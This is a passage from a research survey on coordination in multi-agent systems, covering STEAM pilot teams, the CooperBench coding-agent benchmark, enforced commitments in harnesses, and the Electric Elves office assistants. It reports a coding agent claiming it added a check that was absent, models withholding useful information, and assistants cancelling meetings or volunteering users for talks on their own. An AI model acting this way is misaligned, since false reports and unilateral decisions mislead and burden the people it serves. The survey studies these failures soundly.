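The duty to inform could not have helped the company that waited for its crashed scout, because the scout could not report its own crash. For problems like this, STEAM used ideas from SharedPlans theory, which starts from individual intentions and mutual beliefs instead of a single joint attitude.

A group has a full SharedPlan for an action when three conditions hold. First, the members mutually believe that each of them intends that the group perform the action. Second, they mutually believe in the same recipe, which is the set of steps that make up the action. Third, for every step, some individual or subgroup has a complete plan, and the others believe that it can do the step and intend that it succeed. The others don't need to know the details of that plan. In this theory, "intending that" means having an intention about what a teammate or the whole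 group does. Such intentions give members a reason to help each other, including by passing on useful information.

Real teams mostly have partial SharedPlans. The recipe may be incomplete, a step may be unassigned, or the members may not have reached the necessary mutual beliefs. The theory describes how the members can proceed anyway, for example by volunteering for an unassigned step.

Tambe took several ideas from this account. A joint intention to complete the mission isn't enough, because pilots who agree on the goal can still choose methods that cancel each other out. STEAM's teams therefore formed a new joint intention for each step they carried out together, and subteams did the same for their own steps. Pilots kept track of whether teammates intended to do their parts, without following every detail. Tambe also let developers specify what information a later step would need, so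 that scouts would report the enemy's coordinates as well as reporting that they had finished. In SharedPlans, an agent would have to infer the need for such a message from its intentions and the relations between actions. Collagen applied SharedPlans to conversations between a program and its user.

STEAM's pilots needed to know how a plan depended on each role to detect that it had failed. Developers could specify that a plan required all of its roles, that any one of several was enough, or that one role depended on another. For example, when some pilots wait while scouts check the battle position, the plan requires both the scouts and the waiting pilots. If the only scout crashes, the remaining pilots can infer that the plan is impossible and form a joint intention to repair it. They look for a member or subteam that can scout, rule out any whose current duties are critical, announce the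 replacement and cancel the replacement's old duties.

When the orders assigned nobody to scout, this procedure let another subteam take the job. Nobody could take over from the crashed scout, but the company at least recognized complete failure and returned to base. The company without ammunition could also recognize its failure and return. Its plan to engage the enemy required at least one pilot able to fight, and the pilots' messages showed that none was left.

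After Pynadath and colleagues moved these rules into wrappers, a pilot could see a helicopter crash but might not be able to tell whether the helicopter belonged to the team, because the information about the team was in the wrapper, which could not observe the crash. They therefore had each wrapper request from its pilot the observations that mattered to the current plan. A harness for coding agents could similarly request the test results that affect another agent's task, so that sharing them doesn't depend on either model.

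### When a message is worth sending

If pilots always obeyed the duty to inform, they would use the radio constantly, and in a hostile area each message could reveal their position. In 1996, Tambe limited the duty to messages whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks for the team. The 1997 article turned this into a rule based on expected value.

Suppose a pilot learns a fact that ends a team plan. Let *B* be the benefit of ending the plan in a coordinated way, *C*c the cost of a message, and τ the probability that teammates don't already know the fact. *C*mt is the miscoordination cost, which is what the team loses if some members act on the fact and others don't. The expected values are:

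speaking: *B* − *C*c

silence: (1 − τ)*B* + τ(*B* − *C*mt) = *B* − τ*C*mt

The benefit *B* cancels out when the two are compared, so the pilot should speak if

τ × *C*mt > *C*c

The numbers in this table are invented, but the decisions match the behavior that Tambe describes:

| Situation | τ | *C*mt | τ × *C*mt | *C*c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reaches a waypoint in clear weather | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 5 | Stay silent |
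| Company reaches a waypoint in poor visibility | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 5 | Speak |
| Pilot sees an enemy tank in clear weather | 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 5 | Speak |

In clear weather, the teammates have probably seen the tank too, but the message is still worth sending because the harm would be so great if they hadn't.

Sometimes a pilot can't tell whether an event really ends the plan. The tank might be too far away to matter, and a false alarm would make the company abandon a good route. With δ as the probability that the plan really is over and *C*n as the nuisance cost of a false alarm, the pilot should announce the end of the plan only if

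δ × τ × *C*mt > *C*c + (1 − δ) × *C*n

If δ is 0.5 and *C*n is 20 in the tank example, the left side is 10 and the right side is 15, so the pilot shouldn't make the announcement. STEAM gave the pilot a milder option, a message that the plan is under threat. This message has no nuisance cost, but it is less useful to the team if the danger is real. If the benefit falls by 4 as a result, the expected gain from the warning is 0.5 × (20 − 4) = 8. This is more than the message cost of 5, so the pilot sends the warning. Pilots also sent threat messages when they failed in their own roles, since the team might be able to continue without them.

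A similar rule determined whether a team needed to go through request and confirm at all. If the members had just finished one joint plan and only one next step was available, they could usually start it without exchanging messages.

STEAM's pilots used the values low, medium and high instead of numbers like these, and developers supplied the costs by hand. To estimate τ, the pilots assumed that teammates in the same place had the same sensors and saw the same things, which is wrong when a sensor fails.

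The pilots' cost values don't suit coding agents, but the inequality still applies. A pilot's message could attract enemy fire, while a coding agent's message takes up space in a context window and can distract the model that receives it. With two agents, a message about an abandoned task will nearly always be worth sending, but with fifty, broadcasting every discovery might not be. A harness can also estimate τ better than the pilots could, since it has a record of what each model has received. Leaving the estimate to the models looks riskier, given the benchmark results cited in the proposal for an intention layer. In those results, LLM agents coordinated well on conditions they could observe but struggled to reason about their partners' beliefs and intentions.

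### What the experiments measured

Tambe used STEAM for two kinds of helicopter mission and for simulated robot soccer. In the second kind of mission, Transport, armed escorts protected helicopters that carried troops.

| | Attack | Transport | Robot soccer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest team | 8 | 16 | 11 |
| Total rules per agent | 1,575 | 1,333 | 454 |
| STEAM rules used | 283 | 283 | 110 |
| STEAM rules reused | first use | 100% | 38% |
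| Team plans | 17 | 14 | 11 |

Complete reuse in Transport meant the programmers did not have to write any new coordination rules. But the two helicopter missions were similar and used the same simulator, so soccer is a better test of how general the rules were. Reuse was low there because the players could not reliably tell what others on the field were doing, including whether a teammate had failed to complete a pass. The rules for monitoring roles and making repairs were of little use without that information.

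To test the communication rule, Tambe compared three versions of STEAM. A balanced team followed the rule, a cautious team always communicated, and a reckless team sent a message only when the miscoordination cost was high. Teams of four pilots flew the Attack mission under six conditions:

1. normal conditions;
2. radio channels that let all the pilots hear messages previously meant for the commander;
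3. the same shared channels, with a higher message cost;
4. the same again, with less need for a simultaneous attack;
5. normal channels, but poor visibility;
6. poor visibility, with the option of stopping at certain points on the route.

The balanced team completed its mission every time. It sent fewer messages under the second, third and fourth conditions and more in poor visibility. The cautious team also succeeded every time, but it used 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team never completed the mission. Under normal conditions it got stuck on the way to the battle position, because nobody sent a message that had only a medium miscoordination cost, even though teammates were very unlikely to know its contents already. When all the pilots could hear the commander's messages, the team reached the battle position but got stuck there.

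In tests with larger teams, the cautious team sent so many messages that the single workstation running the simulation could not keep up in real time with more than six pilots in Attack or seven in Transport. The reckless team completed the Transport mission with only one or two messages, so the balanced team was probably still sending more than it needed to. But when the transports arrived late at the meeting point, the reckless team failed and the balanced team adapted.

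These results are good evidence that selective communication helped in this simulator, but weaker evidence that STEAM as a whole was better than hand-written coordination, because all three teams used STEAM. On that comparison, Tambe reports that benchmark runs avoided almost all of the earlier failures and that expert pilots gave favorable evaluations after about ten exercises. He also estimates that reproducing STEAM's behavior by hand in Attack would have taken more than a hundred special-purpose communication plans.

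The experiments could not show how close the rule came to the best possible policy. Pynadath and Tambe tested this on a simpler problem in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011, first published in 2002). An escort helicopter destroys an enemy radar and must decide whether to tell a transport, which can then stop flying low and slowly. The researchers tried 121 combinations of the penalty for sending a message and the chance that the transport would see the radar destroyed. They measured how much reward each policy lost compared with a locally optimal one, which makes the best choice at the moment the escort succeeds.

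| Policy | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell the transport | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never tell it | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low miscoordination cost | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium miscoordination cost | 0.083 | 0.587 |

STEAM's rule therefore cut the average loss by about half or more. But the result depended on a cost that people had to set, and the researchers left out a third setting, high, because it did worse than the other two. STEAM also tended to send too many messages when they were costly and the transport was unlikely to see for itself. Its rule made the same choice early in the flight as near the destination. The better policy took into account how far the transport still had to fly, because even a costly message was worth sending early on but would save little time near the end.

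In many of the combinations, the best policy sometimes left the transport uninformed. This supports Tambe's decision to relax the duty to inform. It also counts against requiring a team to always achieve mutual belief, which is valuable only to the extent that it improves what the team does. Computing the optimal policy took under five seconds in this small problem, but the time grows exponentially with the length of the mission, so a rough rule can still be more practical.

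All of this evidence comes from Tambe's group, which later used STEAM in a research office as part of Electric Elves. Nicholas Jennings had separately built a system based on joint intentions in which a team of three agents managed electricity transport, and found that it reduced wasted effort. His agents always announced when a goal was complete. Pynadath and Tambe confirmed that this policy works better than silence in many situations, but found that silence is better when messages carry a high penalty and teammates can see that the goal is complete.

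### Noticing that a team has split

STEAM could still fail when a message got lost or a sensor broke. In one run, two attackers and a scout were supposed to fly to a waypoint, where the attackers would land while the scout flew on. One attacker failed to detect the waypoint because of a sensor failure, so it kept flying with the scout. It could see that the other attacker had landed but inferred nothing from this. Kaminka and Tambe (1998), in *What is Wrong With Us?*, added about 60 rules that let a pilot detect such failures by comparing itself with its teammates.

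The pilot first infers each teammate's plan from its behavior. Members of a STEAM team should always carry out the same team plan, so any difference in team plan means something has gone wrong. The pilot then works out which belief would explain the difference. In this example, the attacker is still following the flight plan, while its landed teammate seems to have begun waiting at the waypoint. The attacker concludes that its teammate believes the team has reached the waypoint, so it adopts that belief and lands too.

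Kaminka and Tambe tested every combination of pilots missing the waypoint, with either an attacker or the scout monitoring. Of the 14 cases with at least one failure, the monitoring pilot detected the failure in 11, explained it correctly in 9, and recovered in those 9. In two of the three undetected cases, all three pilots had failed together, so their behavior didn't differ. In the third, both attackers missed the waypoint and the scout did not. The monitoring attacker couldn't tell, because a scout flies forward whether it is scouting or still following the flight plan.

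Kaminka and Tambe (2011), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, first published in 2000, proved general results about this ambiguity. A monitoring agent that always chooses the interpretation in which its teammates agree most raises no false alarms but can miss failures. Always choosing the one in which they agree least lets it catch every failure, but it can then raise false alarms. No fixed rule based only on the amount of agreement avoids both errors.

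A team can avoid both if all its members monitor each other. Each member can assume as much agreement as possible, as long as any two team plans would have at least one member behaving visibly differently. At the waypoint, the attackers meet this condition because they fly under one plan and land under the other, so the scout can detect the split that the attacker missed. The proof assumes that the monitors' lists of possible plans always include the real one, and that the team has no subteams with different team plans.

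This method can't transfer directly to coding agents, such as the pairs in the 2026 benchmark CooperBench, because they have no fixed list of plans to match against behavior. But a harness can require each agent to record its current task and the design decisions it is relying on, then compare the records and check them against the log of tool calls, so it doesn't have to infer what the agents are doing from a distance. It would still miss a mistake that all the agents share, as when a scout never found the enemy and Kaminka and Tambe's whole team of pilots agreed to keep waiting.

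## CooperBench: pairs of coding agents on one codebase, 2026

### One feature each

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the closest modern counterpart to Tambe's experiments, has two coding agents work on the same codebase. It contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task consists of two features, such as two new options for the same function, and each agent gets the description of only one.

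Eight of the researchers, all with software engineering experience, wrote the features, tests and reference solutions. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and compatible, since a single reference solution implements every feature for a given version of a library. But in 77% of tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict because they change the same code.

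The agents work at the same time in separate containers, so neither can see the other's edits. They can exchange messages in plain English at any time, and the harness adds each message to the recipient's next prompt. Each agent may take up to 100 actions. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes with Git. If that fails, they try keeping both sides of each conflict, and finally they use a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. A pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent implements both features.

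Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the solo rate. The drop is slightly smaller in the detailed counts. GPT-5 completed 315 tasks alone and 183 in pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 alone and 168 in pairs. All five models did worse in pairs, even though a pair could take twice as many actions as a single agent.

In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The drop was smaller in *CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning for embodied agents. Average success there fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, and the success rates of strong models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly steady.

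### What the messages achieved

Khatua and colleagues also ran pairs that could not exchange messages. Messages reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models. When only a standard Git merge counted, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without, but after the extra merging steps both figures were 27.9%. Across all five models, pairs succeeded on an average of 17.1% of tasks with messages and 17.6% without, although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating.

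One task from the Jinja library shows how this can happen. Two agents had to extend a function that groups items, one with an option for case sensitivity and the other with an option for reverse order. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about which lines to edit. They never confirmed what the default for case sensitivity should be, and the merged code failed. The prompt may have contributed, since it included instructions to prevent merge conflicts and specify line numbers, but none to agree on how the code should behave.

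To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and sorted the causes into three groups:

- expectation (42%): one agent clearly explained what it was doing, but the other acted as if this work wasn't happening;
- commitment (32%): an agent didn't do what it had promised, or made a promise that its partner could not check;
- communication (26%): the agents failed to exchange information, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered.

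In one commitment failure, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged file contained no such check. About three-quarters of the failures happened after the agents had communicated, though this figure is rough because it comes from fifty runs.

Agents can also fail to communicate when nothing prevents it. Under Tambe's rule for pilots, an agent that loses nothing by sending a message should send it whenever silence might do harm. In the experiments of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents lost nothing by sharing information and had instructions to maximize the group's revenue. Several widely used models still withheld information, even though they understood the task. A small bonus for the sender improved results, which suggests that these models were able to help but unwilling.

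### Newer models and shared code

The gap has since narrowed greatly when agents share code, but hardly at all when they don't. In a May report on the full benchmark, CooperBench (2026) let pairs of GPT-5.5 agents exchange code through a shared Git repository. A second CooperBench report (2026), published three days later, included pairs without shared code on a subset of 50 tasks. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 on another subset.

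| Model and set-up | Tasks completed by pairs | Tasks completed by one agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no shared code | 183 of 652 (28%) | 315 of 652 (48%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no shared code | 168 of 652 (26%) | 307 of 652 (47%) |
| GPT-5.5, no shared code | 13 of 48 (27%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |
| GPT-5.5, shared repository | 329 of 645 (51%) | 362 of 652 (56%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 47 (28%) | 26 of 47 (55%) |

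The results on subsets are noisy. GPT-5.5 pairs with a shared repository completed 28 of 50 tasks in one report and 25 in the other. But the difference between 27% and 51% for GPT-5.5 pairs is too large to dismiss. Comparing scores requires knowing which set-up produced them, since CooperBench's software leaves Git sharing off by default.

Shared code also introduced a new failure, with the two GPT-5.5 agents submitting identical changes in 32% of tasks. The project attributes this to agents copying each other's work until both had the same feature and the other feature was lost.

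Du and colleagues found 183 faulty tasks, whose hidden tests require something the public description contradicts, omits or leaves open. In one, a parameter is named "compress" in the description but "compression" in the tests. GPT-5.5 completes 66.3% of the remaining tasks alone and 59.1% in pairs with a shared repository, so the faults don't explain why pairs complete fewer.

### The pilots' failures and the coding agents' failures

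MAST, a taxonomy of failures that Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, covers a wider range of systems. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) describes its data as 1,642 annotated traces from seven frameworks, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and Magentic. Cemri's group derived 14 failure modes from such traces and sorted them into three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Khatua and colleagues labeled the symptoms of failure in a similar way. People read transcripts until they agreed on definitions, and then a language model applied them to the rest.

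*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites MAST's main findings that the systems studied failed between 41% and 87% of the time, and that 79% of the failures came from specification and coordination rather than the limits of the underlying models.

The second figure is easy to overinterpret. Ishfaq and Melo started with 423 traces labeled as misalignment between agents. They set aside 258 in which an agent solved math problems with a partner that only ran its code, because such a partner has no intentions to misjudge. They then examined 242 traces from other frameworks and found 39 that clearly showed one agent failing to account for what another knew or intended. In one of these, a supervising agent worked with account passwords when the agent handling Spotify needed an access token.

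The following table compares Tambe's nine failures with both studies. A match means a similar problem, which may have a different cause.

| Pilots' failure | CooperBench | MAST | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander flew home without telling its company | Agents finished without sending a final status message | Withheld information | Yes |
| Pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle, but its company still planned a detour | Two agents sent no messages, and their combined changes crashed | Withheld information | Yes |
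| Pilot left base before its teammates were ready | In early trials, many agents started coding before coordinating | None | Yes |
| Instructions never reached busy pilots | Questions arrived but got no answer | Ignored input from another agent | Partly |
| Crossed radio channels blocked the commander's message | None | None | No |
| Scout crashed, and its company waited for the report | An agent relied on promised code that never appeared | None | Partly |
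| Lone scout waited for a company that no longer existed | None | None | No |
| Orders assigned nobody to scout | None, since every feature has an owner | Unclear roles | Yes |
| Company out of ammunition didn't realize its mission was over | None | Failure to recognize when to stop | Yes |

The two failures without a match depend on conditions that CooperBench excludes, since its harness delivers every message and neither agent gets shot down. LLM agents do wait endlessly for each other in other settings. In one environment of *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two agents stood in front of a fragile bridge, each waiting for the other to step onto it first.

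In the two largest groups of failures in CooperBench, agents didn't do what they had said they would do, or they heard a teammate's plan and ignored it. Tambe's list of pilot failures includes neither kind. The pilots usually failed because information never arrived or because nobody drew the right conclusion from an event, while the coding agents often had the information and didn't use it.

Developers can copy the duty to inform into a prompt more easily than any other part of a joint intention, but on these figures it would address only the smallest group of failures. STEAM's method of tying a pilot's agreement to its later actions is more relevant, and a prompt cannot reproduce it.

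### Where the analogy breaks down

If a pair of coding agents fails, the best remedy may be to use one agent, since one can often implement both features. Tambe never had to compare a team with a single pilot, because no helicopter could do the work of eight. CooperBench favors using one agent because its features are small, and one model can easily keep both in its context window. The benchmark doesn't test jobs that are too large for that.

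Each pair in the original study was also two copies of the same model. Copies have similar habits, which can help an agent predict its partner but also lead both to do the same job. In one set of GPT-5.5 runs, the most common failures came from changes that merged cleanly but didn't work, for instance because both agents had written their own version of the same helper function. Habits matter in other settings too. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports a substantial gap between agents paired with their own copies and agents paired with others, in most of its environments.

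Tambe's pilots were also copies, but they could predict each other's behavior because they shared rules. Two copies of a language model can choose different designs even after reading the same code.

Finally, programmers have a shared record of the work in the repository, while the pilots had only radio and what they could see. Programmers normally fetch each other's changes and test the combined version before they finish. Agents in the original CooperBench could not do this, which made their situation more like the pilots'. The benchmark is therefore a good test of teamwork through messages, but its results don't reliably show how coding agents perform with ordinary development tools.

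Despite these results, there is evidence that LLM agents can coordinate. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that large numbers of agents had coordinated without being asked to. A smaller controlled study, *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), gave agents a shared store that they could use or ignore. GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated in all 50 of their trials, while one of Google's Pro models never did. The variation came mainly from whether agents wrote to the store, and much less from whether they read it.

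### Why products use a lead agent

Commercial coding tools usually put one agent in charge. According to *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both let a main agent delegate bounded subtasks to subagents. Claude Code also supports teams whose members message each other directly.

The CooperBench project's results support this design. On the full benchmark, a GPT-5.5 team with a lead and one member completed 61% of tasks, compared with 56% for a single agent and 51% for a pair sharing a repository. The team's changes conflicted more often than the pair's (in 79% of tasks, compared with 56%), but the lead was responsible for combining the two features and testing the result, a job nobody in the pair had.

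The project then removed parts of the team's harness one at a time on the 50-task subset. The full version completed 31 of 50 tasks. The team completed 15 of 46 without the shared scratchpad and 20 of 48 without the shared task list. Removing a formal set of request and reply messages did no harm, as the team then completed 35 of 50 tasks on the subset and 62% on the full benchmark. A shared record of the work therefore mattered much more than the format of the messages.

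A lead also creates a bottleneck. In the median task, the lead worked for another 2 minutes and 12 seconds after the other member had finished, about as long as that member had worked in total. The lead is also a single point of failure. In 87% of the team's failures, the combined code was too broken to run any tests. STEAM's teams had leaders, but every pilot had the team plan, so the others could notice that a role was empty and fill it. A subagent that knows only its own subtask can't notice that its lead's role is empty and take over.

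### Single agents with the same budget

Many comparisons between agent teams and single agents are unfair to the single agents because the teams use more computation. Ishfaq and Melo conclude from earlier studies that the simpler system generally performs better when cost and compute are equal. Keeping the best of several attempts by one agent often works as well as using a team.

Keeping the best of several attempts requires a way to recognize it. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) ran a whole team twice on ten tasks and had a language model choose between the results. The team completed five tasks, the same number as with one attempt. Repeated attempts are more useful when tests can identify the right answer.

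Nechepurenko and Shuvalov discuss another source of unfairness. If a team has more tools or retrieved documents than the single agent, the extra information might explain its advantage. They compared five arrangements of calls to Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 prediction-market questions, using the same tools and prompt template for each. They measured total compute but did not fix it. No difference between any two arrangements remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

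Du and colleagues found some evidence for using teams on larger jobs. Their agents built or extended ten programs, with 336 scheduling steps per run. The researchers counted how many groups of related requirements each finished program met in full, and also counted tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

| Set-up | Requirement groups met | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.2% | 3.4 million |
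| Eight agents with shared work and peer review | 16.0% | 45.2 million |
| The same team with software that selects actions | 14.1% | 4.3 million |
| The same team with enforced rules (Relic) | 19.8% | 7.3 million |

The third set-up did considerably better than the single agent and used only about a quarter more tokens. But the single agent didn't have the action-selecting software, so the gain may come from that software rather than the additional agents. The loosely organized team in the second set-up was wasteful, using 13 times as many tokens as the single agent to meet about twice as many requirements.

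### Commitments that a harness can check

Khatua and colleagues suggest giving agents lightweight ways to make promises that a partner can verify. AECP, the Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol of October 2026, does this for teams that build a codebase from scratch. A leader divides the work into modules and assigns them to workers, who can't send each other free-form messages. One type of record holds findings about the code, which the harness shows to any worker that opens the relevant file. Another holds agreements about interfaces, and works as follows:

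1. The worker that owns a module records which functions it will provide, how to call them and what they return.
2. The harness creates placeholder code with that interface, so other workers can start building on it. They register the parts they depend on.
3. When the owner submits the module, the harness compares it with the agreement. If the two provably conflict, the harness rejects the submission, and the owner has to repair the code or revise the agreement.
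4. If the owner revises the agreement, the harness notifies the workers that depend on the changed parts and doesn't let them finish until they have read the new version.

The last step is a rediscovery of the duty to inform, which the harness carries out. Like Tambe's rule, it is selective, but it chooses recipients by their registered dependencies and doesn't estimate the harm of not informing them. The agreement is narrower than a joint intention because it covers interfaces and not the team's goal, and a worker that has read a revision may still fail to adapt its code. The check in the third step examines the code without running it, so it would catch a missing argument but not a function that does the wrong thing.

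Xue and colleagues tested AECP with five models on three benchmarks, using three workers per team. Its average score, the share of hidden tests passed, was 0.521. AECP scored 28.2% higher than a team that used free-form messages, 8.5% higher than a team whose manager merged separate work, and 10.6% higher than a single agent. It also took 16.5% less time than the team that used messages. It used 46% more output tokens than the single agent, but a larger budget alone would probably not have helped that agent, which stopped before reaching its limit in 97% of runs. The researchers did not compare AECP with several attempts by one agent.

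With the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, AECP had a small advantage over a single agent. It scored 0.70 on one benchmark, compared with 0.71 for the single agent, and 0.68 on another, compared with 0.65. When the researchers let the leader choose the team size for 104 tasks, it assigned a single worker to 39. Average time fell by 18.6%, and the score stayed the same.

Relic has a broader set of rules, which agents propose after repeated problems. One such rule requires a review of changes to an interface. Du and colleagues used Relic to measure what enforcement adds to a written rule. New agents passed 25.4% of test cases with no inherited rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when the harness also enforced them. The size of the benefit from enforcement is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points. In a separate experiment where agents developed their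 own rules, removing enforcement lowered the share of requirement groups met from 22.2% to 15.0%.

Both results support the old practice of building commitments into the program that controls an agent. On the same 47 CooperBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 pairs had completed 13, Relic pairs completed 28, and a single agent completed 26. Enforcement removed the penalty for working in pairs but gave pairs no clear advantage over a single agent.

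*CooperAgents* used a simpler commitment, a test that a later agent must not break. The agents worked in sequence. The first implemented its feature and wrote a runnable test for it, and the second had to keep that test passing while adding its own feature. On 14 tasks where second agents had often broken the first feature, this raised the number completed from five to eight. Designs in which agents worked at the same time completed only two or three of the 14. On two other sets of tasks, requiring the test lowered the number completed by one.

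Other proposals try to prevent conflicts by dividing the code in advance. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem. Agents working at the same time get separate parts of the code, and a planner sets the order of merges. *Claim Plane* (2026) has agents declare the changes they intend to make and enforces those declarations, but its larger test on CooperBench tasks was still only planned in July 2026.

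Such divisions are hard to make for closely connected features. When a planner in the *CooperAgents* experiments split 14 tasks by region of the code, 12 of the merges conflicted. The project concluded that nobody knows exactly which lines a feature will change until an agent has written it. A harness that lets agents revise an agreement and makes sure the others read the revision is better suited to these features than one that relies on the original division.

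## Electric Elves: personal assistants in a research office, 2000

The Electric Elves often had to wait for a person to answer a question, which Tambe's simulated pilots and the coding agents in CooperBench never had to do. From June to December 2000, about a dozen of these agents ran day and night at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, handling everyday arrangements for a research group. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) used the deployment to work out how long an agent should wait for a person before deciding for itself.

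### An assistant for each researcher

Ten people used the system heavily. Each had an assistant called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. If a user was running late, Friday could reschedule the meeting and notify the other attendees' Fridays, which told their users. It could also volunteer its user to speak at a research meeting, order lunch, and post the user's location on a web page. Friday contacted users through dialog boxes on their workstations, Palm VII handheld organizers and mobile phones, and it could track them with a GPS receiver attached to the Palm.

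The Fridays coordinated through STEAM. They treated a meeting as a joint activity in which everyone had to arrive at the same time, and each Friday was responsible for getting its user there. To find a speaker, they held an auction in which each Friday bid on its user's behalf, stating whether the user was able and willing to give the talk.

Friday's main difficulty was estimating whether its user would make a meeting, mostly from the user's location and the time left. The user knew much better, but asking was an interruption, and if the user didn't see the question, the other attendees would be left waiting in the meeting room. Most earlier research on adjustable autonomy considered one agent with one user, whereas in an office a late answer also wastes other people's time. LookOut, Microsoft's calendar assistant, made no provision for a user who didn't answer in time.

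### Learned rules and a five-minute limit

In the first design, Friday learned from its user. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*, a short paper by Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000), describes a prototype that used C4.5, a standard machine-learning program that builds decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions and ends in a recommendation. One tree chose what to do about a meeting, such as delaying it by five minutes or canceling it, using eleven attributes, including the number of attendees and the user's location. A second tree predicted whether the user wanted Friday to make that kind of decision alone. Friday collected examples for both trees by suggesting an action in a dialog box and asking whether it should check with the user before making such decisions in future.

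Five people tried the prototype for two weeks. One user's assistant made no more errors after its first ten meetings, and the user gave it full autonomy. Another's kept making errors, apparently because the user handled each meeting differently, and that user gave it no autonomy. With 20 decisions from the first user and 10 from the second, the trial shows little more than that people differ. The assistants were also harder to predict because new rules took effect as soon as the program had learned them. Friday could ask about one meeting and then move a similar one the following week without asking or warning the user that its behavior had changed.

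A more urgent problem appeared when Friday had learned to leave a decision to its user. It then waited indefinitely, even while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore added a time limit. If the user didn't respond within five minutes, Friday acted on its own. This helped, but once the system was running around the clock, it made some serious mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday canceled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too far from its training examples.
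- Pynadath's Friday canceled the group's weekly research meeting after the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

The time limit kept Friday from waiting indefinitely, but it did so by forcing Friday to decide in exactly the cases it had learned to leave to a person. Scerri and colleagues thought that C4.5 might eventually have learned to balance the possible harms, but only from a very large amount of data. The most serious mistakes would have been especially hard to learn to avoid, because a group has few meetings with its division director and would not want many of them wrongly canceled to provide training examples.

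### Strategies for handing over a decision

The researchers replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that specifies who may decide, for how long, and what happens if no decision comes. They wrote each strategy as a string of letters. H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D changes the team's arrangements to allow more time for the decision, which for a meeting usually means postponing it.

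| Strategy | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A | Decides immediately |
| H | Asks the user and waits for as long as it takes |
| H(5)A | Asks, waits up to five minutes, then decides |
| HDA | Asks, postpones the meeting if there is no answer, then decides if there is still none |

When a strategy has no number, as in HDA, the agent times each change for the best expected result. The original time-out used H(5)A for every decision.

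Choosing a strategy requires four quantities. The first is the quality of each party's decision, measured by weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability. A small chance of wrongly canceling an important meeting can make Friday's decision worth much less than the user's. The second is the chance of a reply at each moment. Users took an average of five minutes to answer a dialog box at their workstation, an hour to answer on a Palm, and about two days to decide whether to give a talk.

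The third quantity is the cost of waiting, a form of miscoordination cost. It grows the longer attendees sit in the meeting room, and it is larger for big meetings. The last is the effect of postponing, which gains time but causes disruption. Moving an informal chat is far less disruptive than rescheduling a lecture with a full room.

Let *p*(*t*) be the probability density of a decision at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) the quality of that decision, and *W*(*t*) the cost of having waited until then. The expected utility of a strategy without postponement is

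EU = ∫ *p*(*t*) × [*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*

where the integral runs over all future times, and *p* and *Q* describe whoever is in control at each one. If the agent asks the user and takes over after *T* minutes, this becomes

EU = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) × [*Q*H(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) × [*Q*A(*T*) − *W*(*T*)]

where *Q*H and *Q*A are the qualities of the human's and the agent's decisions, and *S*(*T*) is the probability that the user still hasn't answered after *T* minutes. The first part covers a user who replies in time. The second covers a user who doesn't, so that the team gets the agent's decision after paying the full cost of the wait.

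### When to stop waiting

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 2. A user who hasn't yet replied does so at a rate of 0.1 per minute, so the average reply takes ten minutes. Waiting *t* minutes costs *t*²/10, which means that each minute costs more than the one before. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

By waiting a little longer, the agent gains a chance of getting the better decision, but the cost of waiting also rises. It should take over when the two rates are equal:

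reply rate × (*Q*H − *Q*A) = rate at which the cost of waiting rises

The left side is 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 0.8. The cost *t*²/10 rises at 0.2*t* per minute, which reaches 0.8 after 4 minutes. If the agent's decision is worth −10 instead of 2, because a mistake would do real harm, the left side is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the agent should wait 10 minutes.

The expected utilities show what the wrong time limit costs:

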